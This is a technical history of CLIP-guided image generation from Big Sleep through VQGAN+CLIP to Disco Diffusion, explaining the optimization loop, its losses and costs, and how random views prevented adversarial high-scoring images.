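# CLIP-guided image generation, 2021–2022: from VQGAN+CLIP to Disco Diffusion

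## CLIP, image generators and the people who joined them

CLIP-guided image generation is a method of making pictures from written descriptions by combining two neural networks. One, the generator, turns a set of numbers into an image. The other, CLIP, measures how well an image matches a text. A program generates an image, computes the match, works out which small changes to the generator's input would improve the match, makes those changes and repeats, often for a few hundred rounds. Nobody had built either network for this purpose. Artists and programmers began combining them in January 2021, within days of CLIP's release by the AI company OpenAI. Over the next year and a half they developed the method in public through free programs, the best known of which were Big Sleep, VQGAN+CLIP and Disco Diffusion.

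CLIP was trained to compare existing pictures with captions. The new programs instead used its output as a score and repeatedly changed an image to raise it. A score that works well for sorting photographs is not necessarily reliable when a program alters an image to raise it, and much of the craft of the period went into avoiding images that scored very well but showed nothing recognizable.

### What CLIP measures

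Before CLIP, most image classifiers could recognize only the categories that people had labelled for them by hand. More than 25,000 workers annotated ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, according to OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP*. OpenAI instead used pictures that already had text beside them on the internet, about 400 million pairs by the count in *Generative Search Engines*, by Colton, Smith and colleagues.

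CLIP consists of two encoders. The image encoder $f$ turns an image $x$ into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and the text encoder $g$ turns a text $t$ into a vector of the same length. The CLIP score of the pair is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$s(x,t)=\frac{f(x)\cdot g(t)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(t)\rVert}$$

The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

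At the start of training the encoders' weights are random and the score means nothing. It acquires a meaning through a matching task: for each image, the model has to pick out the text that really accompanied it from among 32,768 randomly sampled ones. With $N$ pairs in a batch, the loss for image $i$ is

$$L_i=-\log\frac{\exp\big(s(x_i,t_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(s(x_i,t_j)/\tau\big)}$$

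where $\tau$ is a learned number that controls how sharply differences in score count. A matching term runs in the other direction, from each text to all the images. The loss falls when the score of the true pair rises, and it also falls when the scores of the wrong pairs drop, which is why researchers call the objective contrastive. OpenAI's best CLIP model needed 256 GPUs for two weeks.

To decide whether a photograph shows a dog or a cat, a user computes its CLIP score against "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picks the label with the higher score. Only the ranking matters for this task. CLIP's training objective doesn't measure whether an image is well made, and it doesn't constrain the scores of images unlike any in the training data. OpenAI reported that even on ordinary photographs, CLIP's answers could change with the wording of the labels, and that it counted objects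 only slightly better than random guessing. There is therefore little reason to expect a search guided by the CLIP score to produce exactly five apples.

### From a score back to an image

Both encoders and the generators are long chains of simple arithmetic, so it is possible to compute a gradient, which measures how much the result would change if each number that went into the calculation rose slightly. Engineers training a network compute the gradient with a procedure called backpropagation and use it to adjust the network's weights. CLIP guidance uses the same procedure but keeps all the weights fixed and adjusts the picture instead.

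In the simplest version the program starts from a random latent $z$, the set of numbers that the generator $G$ takes as input. It produces the image $G(z)$, scores it against the text $t$, and follows the gradient back through CLIP and then through the generator to $z$ itself:

$$z \leftarrow z+\eta\,\nabla_z\, s\big(G(z),t\big)$$

$\eta$ sets the size of the step. After each step, the program generates a new image and repeats the process. Colton and colleagues found that this search sometimes settled on an image after 50 steps and usually before 200. They also passed on informal results from people who had tried evolutionary search, which makes variations on a latent and keeps the better ones without using a gradient. These people found that it was up to three times slower and produced worse images.

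One could skip the generator and apply the gradient directly to the pixels. Using a generator narrows the search, because changing $z$ can only yield images the generator can produce. How much this helps depends on the generator, and people attached three main kinds to CLIP.

### GANs, VQGAN and diffusion models

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, takes in random numbers and puts out an image in a single pass. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the design, in which two networks train against each other. The generator $G$ makes images from noise. The discriminator $D$ receives an image and outputs the probability that it came from the real training data. The two pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

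$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. After training, a user needs only the generator to make pictures. BigGAN, the GAN in Big Sleep, takes a second input, a vector that selects among 1,000 categories of object. Its makers had aimed to produce realistic photographs of things like hamburgers and dogs, and Colton and colleagues were surprised that any of its latents gave a reasonable picture for "The inside of a black hole".

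VQGAN is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs a close copy of it. Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, designed it to compress the image into a small grid of vectors, typically 16 by 16 for an image of 256 by 256 pixels. The encoder computes a vector for each cell, and the model replaces that vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, usually of 1,024 entries. The decoder rebuilds the image from the grid. To keep the copies sharp despite the heavy compression, Esser and colleagues added a discriminator, the "GAN" in the name, which examines the output patch by patch.

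"Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis", the paper that introduced VQGAN, generated new images using a transformer trained to predict which codebook entries belong together across the grid. VQGAN+CLIP omitted the transformer and used only the CLIP gradient to choose the contents of each cell. As a result, the decoder produced convincing local texture, but no part of the generator controlled the overall composition.

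A diffusion model works in many small steps. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used 1,000. In training, the program takes a clean image $x_0$ and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$ to a degree set by the step number $t$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so almost nothing of the image remains at the last step. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict the noise. To make a picture, the program starts from pure noise and runs through the steps in reverse. At each step it subtracts a little of the predicted noise and, except at the end, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. The same equation, solved for $x_0$ with the predicted noise in place of the real noise, gives a clean-image estimate, a guess at the finished picture, at every step. The image forms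 over hundreds of steps, and at each one a gradient from CLIP can push it towards a text.

### From DeepDream to Disco Diffusion

The idea of running an image classifier backwards to produce pictures predates CLIP. In 2015 Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka at Google published DeepDream, a program that alters a photograph step by step so that chosen neurons in a classifier respond more strongly. Its swirling, psychedelic pictures became very popular. Crowson, Biderman and colleagues eventually wrote up the most widely used CLIP method in *VQGAN-CLIP* (2022), where they acknowledge that DeepDream rests on "the same core idea". CLIP added language, so users could steer an image towards any phrase instead of only towards features a classifier had learned.

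OpenAI announced CLIP on 5 January 2021 together with DALL-E, a much larger model trained to produce images directly from text. It published CLIP's code and weights, the learned numbers needed to run the model, but not DALL-E's. Colton and colleagues wrote that the company was reserving DALL-E for commercial use. People who wanted to generate pictures from text could therefore use CLIP to judge how well an image matched a sentence, but they needed another model to produce the image.

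The main chronicle of what followed is ML Berkeley's *Alien Dreams*, an essay Charlie Snell wrote in mid-2021 while the scene was still forming. By its account, the first experiments took a day to appear. The most notable came from Ryan Murdock (@advadnoun on Twitter) and the artist Mario Klingemann (@quasimondo). Within a couple of weeks, Murdock had released Big Sleep, which joined CLIP to BigGAN. He named it after DeepDream and the film noir *The Big Sleep*.

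Early results looked better on Twitter than they did in ordinary use. Colton, Murdock and their colleagues warned in their paper that so much cherry-picking could give "an overly successful view" of the method. When they ran Big Sleep on prompts that asked for a subject in the style of a well-known painter, they judged only around 20% of the images good enough to show.

ML Berkeley dates the first experiments combining CLIP with VQGAN to around early April 2021 and attributes them to Murdock and Katherine Crowson, a programmer and artist who posted as @RiversHaveWings. The procedure was mostly the same as Big Sleep's, with a different generator, but the pictures looked very different. Snell thought they looked less like paintings and more like sculpture, as if someone had made the objects by hand. Swapping generators soon became routine. When OpenAI released DALL-E's image decoder, though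 still not the part that reads text, Murdock was posting pictures made with it in under eight hours.

Crowson then moved the method to diffusion models. The 2021 notebooks used either a diffusion model with no text input, which OpenAI had trained on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, or Crowson's own adaptation of an OpenAI model at 512 by 512. Other people then altered the notebooks. Daniel Russell changed the settings so that a picture took between 15 and 100 steps instead of 1,000, and a programmer called Somnai packaged the result with a friendlier interface as Disco Diffusion. Version 1 dates from 29 October 2021, according to the *Disco Diffusion* change log (Somnai, Letts and colleagues, 2022). Version 5, with three-dimensional camera movement by Adam Letts, followed on 20 February 2022. The project describes itself as a "frankensteinian amalgamation of notebooks, models and techniques"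 and credits more than a dozen people, many under pseudonyms.

### Who first joined VQGAN to CLIP

Accounts differ on who originated the technique. The contributions list in Crowson and colleagues' paper says that Crowson had the idea of combining the two models and led the development. The acknowledgements say that Murdock simultaneously developed "a very similar technique" but did not release it, and that he declined an invitation to be a co-author. Stochastic Labs' *Ryan Murdock (Advadnoun)*, a biography from an artists' residency, credits Murdock with having "originated the approach". PyTTI-Tools' *A brief history of PyTTI*, written by people who built on both programmers' work, says that Crowson published a notebook inspired by Murdock's work.

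A paper's list of its own authors' contributions and a residency biography are not neutral sources, so the firmest evidence is two tweets by Murdock that the 2022 paper cites. In one he reports that the VQGAN decoder works, and in the other he says he is using a version of CLIP with VQGAN. The tweets' ID numbers encode their dates, 4 and 6 March 2021, about a month before the public release that the paper dates to April. Murdock was therefore working on the combination by early March, but the paper doesn't say when Crowson started, so the tweets don't settle who was first.

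The accounts are also partly about different things. Murdock had demonstrated the general method, using CLIP gradients to steer a GAN's latent, with Big Sleep in January, and VQGAN+CLIP follows it closely. But Crowson wrote the VQGAN notebook that other people copied and extended.

### Notebooks, Discord and ten million pictures

Nearly all of this happened in Google Colab, a free service that lets people run Python programs on Google's machines through a web browser. A Colab notebook is a document that mixes code with explanation, and its author can hide the code behind text boxes and drop-down menus, so that a user only has to type a prompt and press a button. Google also lends the user a graphics processor, and few people had a large enough one at home. When Crowson and colleagues talked to users of VQGAN+CLIP, they found that most of those who modified the method worked in notebooks,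 because many did not consider themselves programmers and many had no suitable hardware. Crowson and colleagues describe these as casual conversations, not a systematic survey.

The team kept VQGAN+CLIP under 11 gigabytes of graphics memory so that it would fit on an Nvidia K80, the largest processor that a free Colab account could easily get. The paper says a full run in Colab takes under three minutes, but its own measurements are longer, at about 935 seconds per picture on a K80 and 188 seconds on the far more expensive V100. GLIDE, a later OpenAI model that makes images directly from text, needed 96 seconds on the K80, but training its small public version had taken the equivalent of about 19,200 hours on a V100. VQGAN+CLIP required no training beyond what had already gone into its two parts, so an amateur could test a new idea the same afternoon.

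Notebooks were also easy to copy, and people copied them constantly. Crowson's first one led to what PyTTI-Tools calls "a litany of variants", each with its own twist. Henry Rachootin combined the best parts of several into PyTTI, which he shared with paying supporters in a closed test for some months. The last test version came out in late November 2021. Colton and colleagues noted that the early notebooks were fragile, and that after a small edit a program could still run but produce images unrelated to the prompt.

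The same people compared results on Discord, a chat service. The most important server belonged to EleutherAI, an open research collective that had formed on Discord. A user called BoneAmputee wrote a bot for it that took prompts from the chat and posted the finished pictures there. The cloud company CoreWeave provided the computing power. Anyone in the channel could see how a phrase or setting changed other people's images, and Crowson and colleagues credit the bot with letting a great many people refine the method quickly. Much of what people learned in this period about crops, distortions and prompt wording spread through chat messages and code comments long before it appeared in a paper, and some of it was never published in one.

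By April 2022, Crowson and colleagues counted more than a dozen apps that sold access to VQGAN+CLIP, among them NightCafe, Wombo Art and starryai, and reported that people had used the method more than 10 million times across such sites. They do not break the figure down by site or explain how they arrived at it, so it is best read as an order of magnitude. They also reported sales of more than 500 NFTs (digital certificates of ownership), citing a single tweet from the account of Klingemann, who had profited from NFTs himself. Elliott (2022) reports in *CLIP Art and The New Aesthetics of AI* that Klingemann's project Botto, which generates images guided by community votes, made $1 million in sales within weeks.

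The period ended fairly abruptly on 22 August 2022. Willison's *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022) records that Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model comparable to DALL-E, to the public that day, weights included. The model had learned from captioned images to draw what a text describes, so it did not need to search for an image that scored well with CLIP. It ran in 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, well under the limit that the VQGAN+CLIP team had set to suit free accounts. Two of VQGAN's three authors, Patrick Esser and Robin Rombach, had led the work, and Stability AI thanked the EleutherAI community for its support in the *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. Disco Diffusion's last listed update, on 31 December 2022, repaired its 3D mode. Crowson's diffusion method still runs online in Media Synthesis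 Museum's demonstration *CLIP-Guided Diffusion*, which the museum describes as an attempt to keep the technique alive.

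## The VQGAN+CLIP loop, step by step

VQGAN+CLIP makes a picture by repeating one short calculation, 400 times in the experiments that Crowson and colleagues published. Before the first round, the program runs the prompt through CLIP's text encoder and keeps the resulting vector. Each round then goes as follows:

1. VQGAN's decoder turns the current latent grid into an image.
2. The program makes several randomly altered copies of the image, which steadies the gradient and makes unreadable high-scoring patterns harder to reach.
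3. CLIP's image encoder turns each copy into a vector.
4. The program measures how far each of these vectors lies from the text vector and averages the results into one number, the loss.
5. Backpropagation carries the gradient of the loss back through CLIP, the alterations and the decoder to the latent grid.
6. An optimizer called Adam changes the grid slightly in the direction that should lower the loss.

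The paper describes these steps briefly, and some details are only in the code. A public demo on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and programs, has a working version of Crowson's notebook in fewer than 400 lines, including changes by several later contributors.

### The latent grid

The latent is a grid with one vector in each cell, and its size depends on which VQGAN the program loads. The demonstration uses one trained on ImageNet. Its configuration file, also on Hugging Face, specifies a codebook of 16,384 entries with 256 numbers each, sixteen times as many entries as Esser, Rombach and Ommer usually used in their own experiments. The file lists five levels of resolution, so the encoder halves the width and height of an image four times, and each cell of the grid stands for a block of 16 by 16 pixels. An image 512 pixels square therefore has 32 by 32 cells. The model card in Hugging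 Face's *VQGAN-f16-16384* gives the same total of 1,024. The number of values that the optimizer can change is

$$32\times 32\times 256 = 262{,}144$$

This is a large number for a compressed image, a third of the picture's 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 colour values. In some versions of VQGAN, the latent has more values than the picture. *pytti VQGAN checkpoints (preservation mirror)*, a collection uploaded to Hugging Face under the name Somnai in August 2026 because the original download sites were disappearing, includes a model, trained on the OpenImages photographs, whose cells cover only 8 by 8 pixels. With 256 numbers per cell, its latent for a 512 × 512 image has 1,048,576 values.

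The tighter restriction comes from the codebook lookup, which swaps the vector $z_{ij}$ in each cell for the nearest entry $c_k$:

$$q(z_{ij})=\underset{c_k}{\arg\min}\;\lVert z_{ij}-c_k\rVert$$

The decoder receives only these entries. Choosing one of 16,384 entries takes 14 bits, so the 1,024 choices that determine a 512-pixel picture take 14,336 bits, or less than two kilobytes. The same picture stored as plain colour values takes 768 kilobytes. The optimizer can change its 262,144 numbers freely, but they affect the image only by determining which entry each cell is closest to.

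### From the CLIP score to the loss

CLIP's vectors can have any length, so the code first scales each one to length 1. For an image vector $x$ and a text vector $y$, it then computes

$$L(x,y)=2\,\arcsin\!\left(\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert}{2}\right)^{2}$$

The formula is a roundabout way of measuring an angle. If the two unit vectors are at an angle $\theta$, the squared length of the straight line between their tips is

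$$\lVert x-y\rVert^2 = 2-2\cos\theta = 4\sin^2\!\left(\frac{\theta}{2}\right)$$

Half the length of that line is therefore $\sin(\theta/2)$, and the arcsine turns it back into $\theta/2$. Squaring and doubling gives

$$L = 2\left(\frac{\theta}{2}\right)^2=\frac{\theta^2}{2}$$

The loss is half the square of the angle $\theta$ in radians. Crowson and colleagues call it a squared spherical distance, because $\theta$ is the length of the shortest path between the two tips along the surface of a sphere of radius 1.

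Suppose a copy of the image has a CLIP score of 0.30. The angle whose cosine is 0.30 is 1.266 radians, or about 73 degrees, and the loss is 1.266² / 2 ≈ 0.80. If the score rises to 0.35, the angle shrinks to 1.213 radians and the loss falls to about 0.74. An image whose vector matched the text vector exactly would have a loss of zero.

One could just as well use the negative of the CLIP score as the loss, and in this range it would make little difference. The slope of $L$ with respect to the score $s$ is

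$$\frac{dL}{ds}=-\frac{\theta}{\sin\theta}$$

which is −1.33 at a score of 0.30 and −1.30 at 0.35. The spherical loss therefore behaves almost like the plain score multiplied by a constant. It does give slightly more weight to the copies that match worst, since the slope gets steeper as the angle grows. The formula outlived the notebook, and perceptor, a later programming library, contains it unchanged.

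The program computes $L$ for each altered copy and averages the results. A detail that lowers $L$ for one copy but raises it for the others may not lower the average.

### Getting the gradient past the codebook

Most of the path back from the loss to the latent is ordinary backpropagation, but the codebook lookup blocks the gradient. If one of the numbers in a cell changes by a tiny amount, the closest codebook entry will almost always stay the same, so the decoder receives the same input and produces the same picture. The true gradient is therefore zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the few points where the closest entry changes, so an optimizer that used it would never change the latent.

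VQGAN's training has the same problem, because the lookup sits between the encoder and the decoder. Esser and colleagues dealt with it by using a straight-through estimator, which copies the gradient from one side of the lookup to the other as though the lookup were not there. VQGAN+CLIP uses the same trick on the latent. In symbols, the decoder's input is

$$z_q = z+\mathrm{sg}\big[q(z)-z\big]$$

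where sg, for "stop gradient", tells the software to treat the bracket as a constant. On the way forward the two $z$ terms cancel and the decoder receives the codebook entry $q(z)$. On the way back the bracket contributes nothing, so the gradient with respect to $z_q$ passes to $z$ unaltered.

The resulting gradient is approximate because it describes how the loss would change if the decoder's input moved slightly, but the input can only jump to another codebook entry, which may be some distance away and in a slightly different direction. A latent vector can also drift for several rounds with no visible effect, then cross a boundary and change that patch of the picture all at once. The method still works because the codebook has many entries and each round computes a new gradient at the decoder's current input.

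### The update

Instead of moving each number in proportion to its gradient, Adam keeps two running averages for it, $m$ for the gradient $g$ and $v$ for the gradient's square. With the settings in the paper, the update is

$$m\leftarrow 0.9\,m+0.1\,g$$

$$v\leftarrow 0.999\,v+0.001\,g^2$$

$$z\leftarrow z-0.15\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\varepsilon}$$

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the first round the fraction is almost exactly 1 or −1, so every number with an appreciable gradient moves by 0.15, regardless of the gradient's size. Later, a number whose gradient keeps the same sign still moves by about 0.15 a round, while one whose gradient keeps changing sign hardly moves.

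Multiplying the whole loss by a constant therefore has almost no effect on the picture. The step size and the number of rounds do matter, and users could trade one for the other. The paper's 400 rounds at 0.15 let a latent number move about 60 units if its gradient never changes direction. The sliders in the Hugging Face demonstration start at 100 rounds and a step size of 0.6, which allows the same distance in a quarter of the time but with coarser steps. Schölzel (2022), who experimented independently with an adapted version of the notebook, found in *CLIP-Guided Image Synthesis* that 500 rounds mostly gave stable and attractive results.

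After each update, the demonstration also clamps each component of the latent vectors to the range of values that component takes in the codebook. Without this limit, a vector could drift far outside the region containing the codebook entries and take many updates to return, while the lookup kept choosing an entry at the edge.

### A penalty on the latent

With the loop as described so far, Crowson and colleagues found that pictures tended to lack structure. The altered copies helped, but patches of unwanted texture often remained. Daniel Kornis, one of the co-authors, developed a remedy, a penalty on the size of the numbers in the latent:

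$$\text{Loss}=L_{\text{CLIP}}+\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}Z_i^2$$

Here $L_{\text{CLIP}}$ is the average loss over the copies, $Z_i$ is one number in the latent, $N$ is the total number of them, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the L2 penalty. The penalty's gradient for each number is $2\alpha Z_i/N$, which gives a stronger pull towards zero the further the number is from zero.

The penalty has the most effect where CLIP's gradient is weak or keeps changing direction. In parts of the picture that strongly affect the match with the text, the CLIP term outweighs the penalty and the cells keep their content. Elsewhere the vectors shrink toward zero, and all vectors close enough to zero have the same nearest codebook entry, so these cells tend to end up with the same content and the stray texture disappears. This fits the paper's explanation that the penalty sends codes carrying little information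 to zero.

The paper describes the penalty as decaying "by 0.005 over the course of generation", which leaves the schedule unclear, and gives no value for $\alpha$. If the weight shrank by 0.5% each round, about 13% of it would remain after 400 rounds. If 0.005 were the total reduction, the decay would hardly matter unless $\alpha$ was very small. The Hugging Face code contains a much faster schedule, in which the weight after $i$ rounds is proportional to $1/(2i+1)$ and drops by more than 95% after ten rounds, but that line is disabled, so the demonstration runs without it.

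Crowson and colleagues compared three ways of handling the latent. The oldest, codebook sampling, adjusted a set of probabilities over the codebook entries for each cell, rather than a vector. With 16,384 entries, a 512-pixel image would need nearly 16.8 million probabilities, 64 times as many numbers as the vector version, and the team found this method too slow for interactive use. The second used the plain quantized latent with the lookup and the straight-through estimator, and the third added the penalty.

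They ran all three on four prompts, including "a forest rendered in the Unreal Engine" and "a watercolor painting of the universal library". They judged that the penalized version produced finer detail and that the other two tended to look muddled. Combining the penalty with codebook sampling didn't work, because the sampling tended to settle on particular entries before the penalty took effect. The developers assessed the twelve pictures themselves, so the comparison supports their choice of default but doesn't show how large or consistent the improvement was.

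### Starting from an existing picture

A run normally starts from noise. To edit an existing picture, the user supplies it with a text that describes the desired change. VQGAN's encoder converts the picture to a latent grid, and the loop proceeds from that grid as before. The first decoded image is a close copy of the original, and each round changes it to match the text better.

Nothing in the basic loss holds the picture near its starting point, so a long enough run can replace it altogether. Stopping early is one way to prevent this. The demonstration offers another, an optional term that penalizes the distance between the current latent and the original one:

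$$\frac{w}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\big(Z_i-Z_i^{\text{start}}\big)^2$$

It has the same form as the L2 penalty but pulls towards the starting picture instead of towards zero. The weight $w$ is zero by default.

Crowson and colleagues compared VQGAN+CLIP with Open-Edit, an earlier program for editing photographs using text, mostly on the kinds of edits Open-Edit's makers had chosen to demonstrate. When the edit was to make a bus red, VQGAN+CLIP recoloured the bus, whereas Open-Edit changed the colour of the entire picture. Open-Edit also had trouble changing the weather, because it preserves a scene by keeping its edges in place, and turning a cloudy sky sunny requires altering some of them. The comparison consists of side-by-side examples, without ratings or a count of failures.

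Many users put starting images to a use the developers had not planned. They stopped a run partway, painted out whatever they disliked, and restarted from the corrected picture. The CLIP gradient was poor at steering composition, and this let users do it by hand.

### Masks

A user can change only part of a picture by using a mask to mark the cells that may change. The program sets the gradient to zero in all the other cells, so Adam leaves them as they are. The pixels in the protected area can still change slightly, because VQGAN's decoder draws each patch using information from neighbouring cells and, in one layer, from the whole grid.

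Louis Castricato, another co-author, worked out how to make the mask with CLIP itself, so that the user only has to name the thing to replace. In the appendix to the published paper, Crowson and colleagues describe the procedure for turning, say, a jacket into fur:

1. Cut the original picture into many smaller crops.
2. Score each crop against the source phrase, "jacket".
3. Write each score at the position of the crop's centre, which gives a rough map of where the jacket is.
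4. Rescale the map and keep the parts above a threshold.

For each crop of the new picture, the optimizer then minimizes a weighted sum of the distances to two CLIP vectors, one for the original image and one for the target phrase. The first distance preserves some of the original structure, and the second adds the fur. The paper's second example turns windmills into mushrooms.

The published threshold is two standard deviations below the average of the map. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 98% of the picture would lie above it, and the mask would exclude almost nothing. Either the description contains a mistake or the code does something more that the appendix leaves out.

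### Several prompts at once

Since the loss is just a number, a user can add several of them together. With texts $t_1,\dots,t_K$ and weights $w_1,\dots,w_K$, the total is

$$L_{\text{total}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,L(x,t_k)$$

again averaged over the altered copies. If two texts have equal weight, the sum is smallest for an image vector exactly halfway along the arc between the two text vectors. Crowson and colleagues call this prompt addition. They ran "A watercolor painting" and "A baseball game" as separate prompts and got a picture quite similar to the one for "A watercolor painting of a baseball game". A charcoal drawing and a farm gave the same result. Both pairs consist of a subject and a medium, which combine easily. They don't test whether addition can express a relation, such as which of two objects is on top of the other, and a sum has no way of recording one.

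In the notebooks, users separated prompts with a vertical bar and wrote a weight as a colon followed by a number. The same convention appears in the instructions for a command-line version on Hugging Face. The demonstration's code also accepts negative weights, which reverse the sign of the distance so that the optimizer pushes the picture away from the text.

A third number sets a stopping point. Once a copy's loss for a prompt falls below that value, the prompt no longer contributes any gradient for that copy. With a stopping point of 0.80, for example, the prompt stops affecting a copy once its CLIP score passes 0.30. The default is minus infinity, so in ordinary use the program kept adjusting the picture to raise the score until the rounds ran out, whether or not the picture was still improving.

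Prompts could also be pictures. The program runs a target image through the same random alterations, encodes the results with CLIP, and treats those vectors like text vectors. Colton and colleagues, who credit Mario Klingemann with pioneering the idea, added it to Big Sleep as a weighted sum of the distances to a text and to an image. They used it to generate faces that resembled a given person and reflected a phrase. Unlike a starting image, which the optimizer can leave behind, a target image keeps guiding the result in every round, though only toward the features that CLIP's vector captures.

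### What a picture cost

This flexibility made the method slow, because each of the 400 rounds requires a pass forward through the decoder and CLIP and another pass back. Crowson and colleagues timed ten runs of VQGAN+CLIP on each of three Nvidia graphics processors. They did the same for minDALL-E, a 1.3-billion-parameter independent imitation of DALL-E, and for GLIDE (filtered), the small public version of GLIDE.

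| Program | K80 | P100 | V100 | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN+CLIP | 935.2 s | 654.3 s | 188.3 s | none |
| minDALL-E | 216.0 s | 60.0 s | 16.3 s | 792 V100-hours |
| GLIDE (filtered) | 96.2 s | 19.2 s | 9.7 s | 19,200 V100-hours |

On a V100, one round takes a little under half a second. In the table, VQGAN+CLIP is 4.3 times slower than minDALL-E and 9.7 times slower than GLIDE on the K80, and 11.6 and 19.4 times slower on the V100. The paper's summary understates the gap, giving the figures as about three and ten times.

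The authors' defence is that the other two models had to be trained first. Somebody who trains a model and then uses it pays a large amount once and a small amount per picture, so there is a number of pictures at which the two approaches have cost the same. It is the training time divided by the time saved on each picture. For minDALL-E on a V100,

$$\frac{792\times 3600}{188.3-16.3}\approx 16{,}600$$

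and for GLIDE (filtered),

$$\frac{19{,}200\times 3600}{188.3-9.7}\approx 387{,}000$$

The paper gives 15,800 and 384,000. The conference proceedings version by Crowson and colleagues repeats both figures next to the same table, so the discrepancy was not corrected before publication. It is too small to affect the argument. The GLIDE figure is also approximate, because GLIDE's makers reported 400 days on an A100, a newer processor, and Crowson's team converted this by counting each A100-hour as two V100-hours.

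The comparison is more relevant to people who wanted to change the method than to those who only wanted pictures. It counts the training of minDALL-E and GLIDE but leaves out that of CLIP and VQGAN, on the grounds that others had already trained and released them. By early 2022 the same was true of minDALL-E and GLIDE (filtered), so someone who only wanted pictures could download either and save time from the first image. Changing GLIDE, however, could mean training it again. Raters in the paper's small evaluation also preferred the VQGAN+CLIP pictures.

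The community as a whole quickly passed the break-even point. If each of the 10 million uses that Crowson and colleagues counted had taken 188 seconds on a V100, the total would be about 523,000 hours. Either of the other models could have made as many pictures in about 46,000 hours, including training. The commercial sites may have used shorter runs, so the real total was probably lower. But runs would have had to be eleven times shorter for the totals to match. On the method's project page at EleutherAI, Crowson and colleagues accept that its results tend to be worse than those of trained text-to-image models and describe it as "orders of magnitude cheaper". That is true of building a system, but not of running one at scale.

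Another way to reduce the computation was to train a network to approximate the loop's result. Replicate's *feed forward vqgan clip*, a program built largely on the notebook's code, takes a prompt and outputs a complete VQGAN latent in one pass. Its training uses the same kind of loss, the distance between CLIP's vectors for the image and the text, but the gradient adjusts the new network's weights instead of one picture's latent. This optimization is done once, over a whole collection of prompts, and the trained network also handles prompts outside that collection. Such a network can give nearly the same picture every time for a given prompt, so the program has an optional extra loss that rewards variety.

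## Unreadable high-scoring images and the random views that prevented them

The VQGAN+CLIP loop makes several randomly altered copies of the image for CLIP to score. Without these copies, the optimizer tends to produce adversarial images, which CLIP scores highly but people can't recognize as what the text describes. The same problem occurred with photographs, GANs, pen strokes and 3D objects, and random views were the usual remedy.

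### High scores without a visible match

The shortest demonstration needs no generator. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *FuseDream*, took a photograph and changed its pixels with the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, a standard attack on image classifiers. The attack takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the score with respect to every colour value in the image, keeps only the sign of each number, and moves every value by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score:

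$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x s(x,t)\big)$$

No colour value changes by more than $\varepsilon$, so with a small enough $\varepsilon$ the new image looks the same as the old one. The score can still change a great deal, because the tiny gains add up:

$$s(x',t)-s(x,t)\approx\varepsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

CLIP's usual input is 224 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that moving one of these numbers from its minimum to its maximum would change the score by 0.00005 on average. Shifting all of them by 4/255 of that range, each in the direction that raises the score, would then raise it by about 0.12 if the slopes stayed constant. Liu and colleagues' attack left the photograph almost identical to the original but gave it a much higher CLIP score.

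Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, measured how general the weakness is beyond that one photograph. They used a repeated version of the attack, which takes ten smaller steps and computes a new gradient before each, and they limited the total change in any colour value to 4/255 of its range. Their attack lowered the match with the correct label instead of raising the match with a chosen text, but it relied on the same sensitivity. Averaged over 13 collections of images, CLIP labelled 62.57% of the untouched images correctly and 0.11% of the altered ones.

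*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) attributes the failure to CLIP's compression of images. CLIP reduces an image's 150,528 numbers to a vector of 512, so a vast number of different images must have nearly the same vector. Some are readable pictures, and others look like noise. The CLIP score alone doesn't steer a search toward the readable ones.

Liu and colleagues found that even when a generator limited the search, the CLIP score could rise without the picture coming to match the prompt. They started BigGAN, the generator in Big Sleep, from a latent that produced a picture of a dog and raised the CLIP score for "A photo of a cat". The score rose, but the picture changed only slightly in colour and still showed a dog. When they repeated the run with random views, the dog soon turned into a white cat, and the CLIP score measured without random views rose by a similar amount.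 BigGAN could therefore produce a cat that scored about as well as the altered dog, but the search without random views never reached it because it could raise the score close to where it started.

Frans, Soros and Witkowski (2021) had the same problem with *CLIPDraw*, a program that arranges curved pen strokes instead of using a generator. They gave it 256 strokes and 250 steps. Without random views, the drawings scored high but were "nonsense when viewed by humans". Schaldenbrand, Liu and Oh (2022), who built on that program in *StyleCLIPDraw*, attributed the problem to minor flaws in CLIP that an optimizer can exploit.

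### Averaging over random views

The remedy is to score many altered copies of the image and raise their average. Liu and colleagues call this average AugCLIP:

$$s_{\text{Aug}}(x,t)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[s(a(x),t)\big]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}s\big(a_k(x),t\big)$$

Here $a$ is a random alteration, $\pi$ is the distribution from which the program draws it, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible draws. No program can try every alteration, so it averages over $n$ draws. The notebooks had been doing this for months when Liu and colleagues named it in December 2021.

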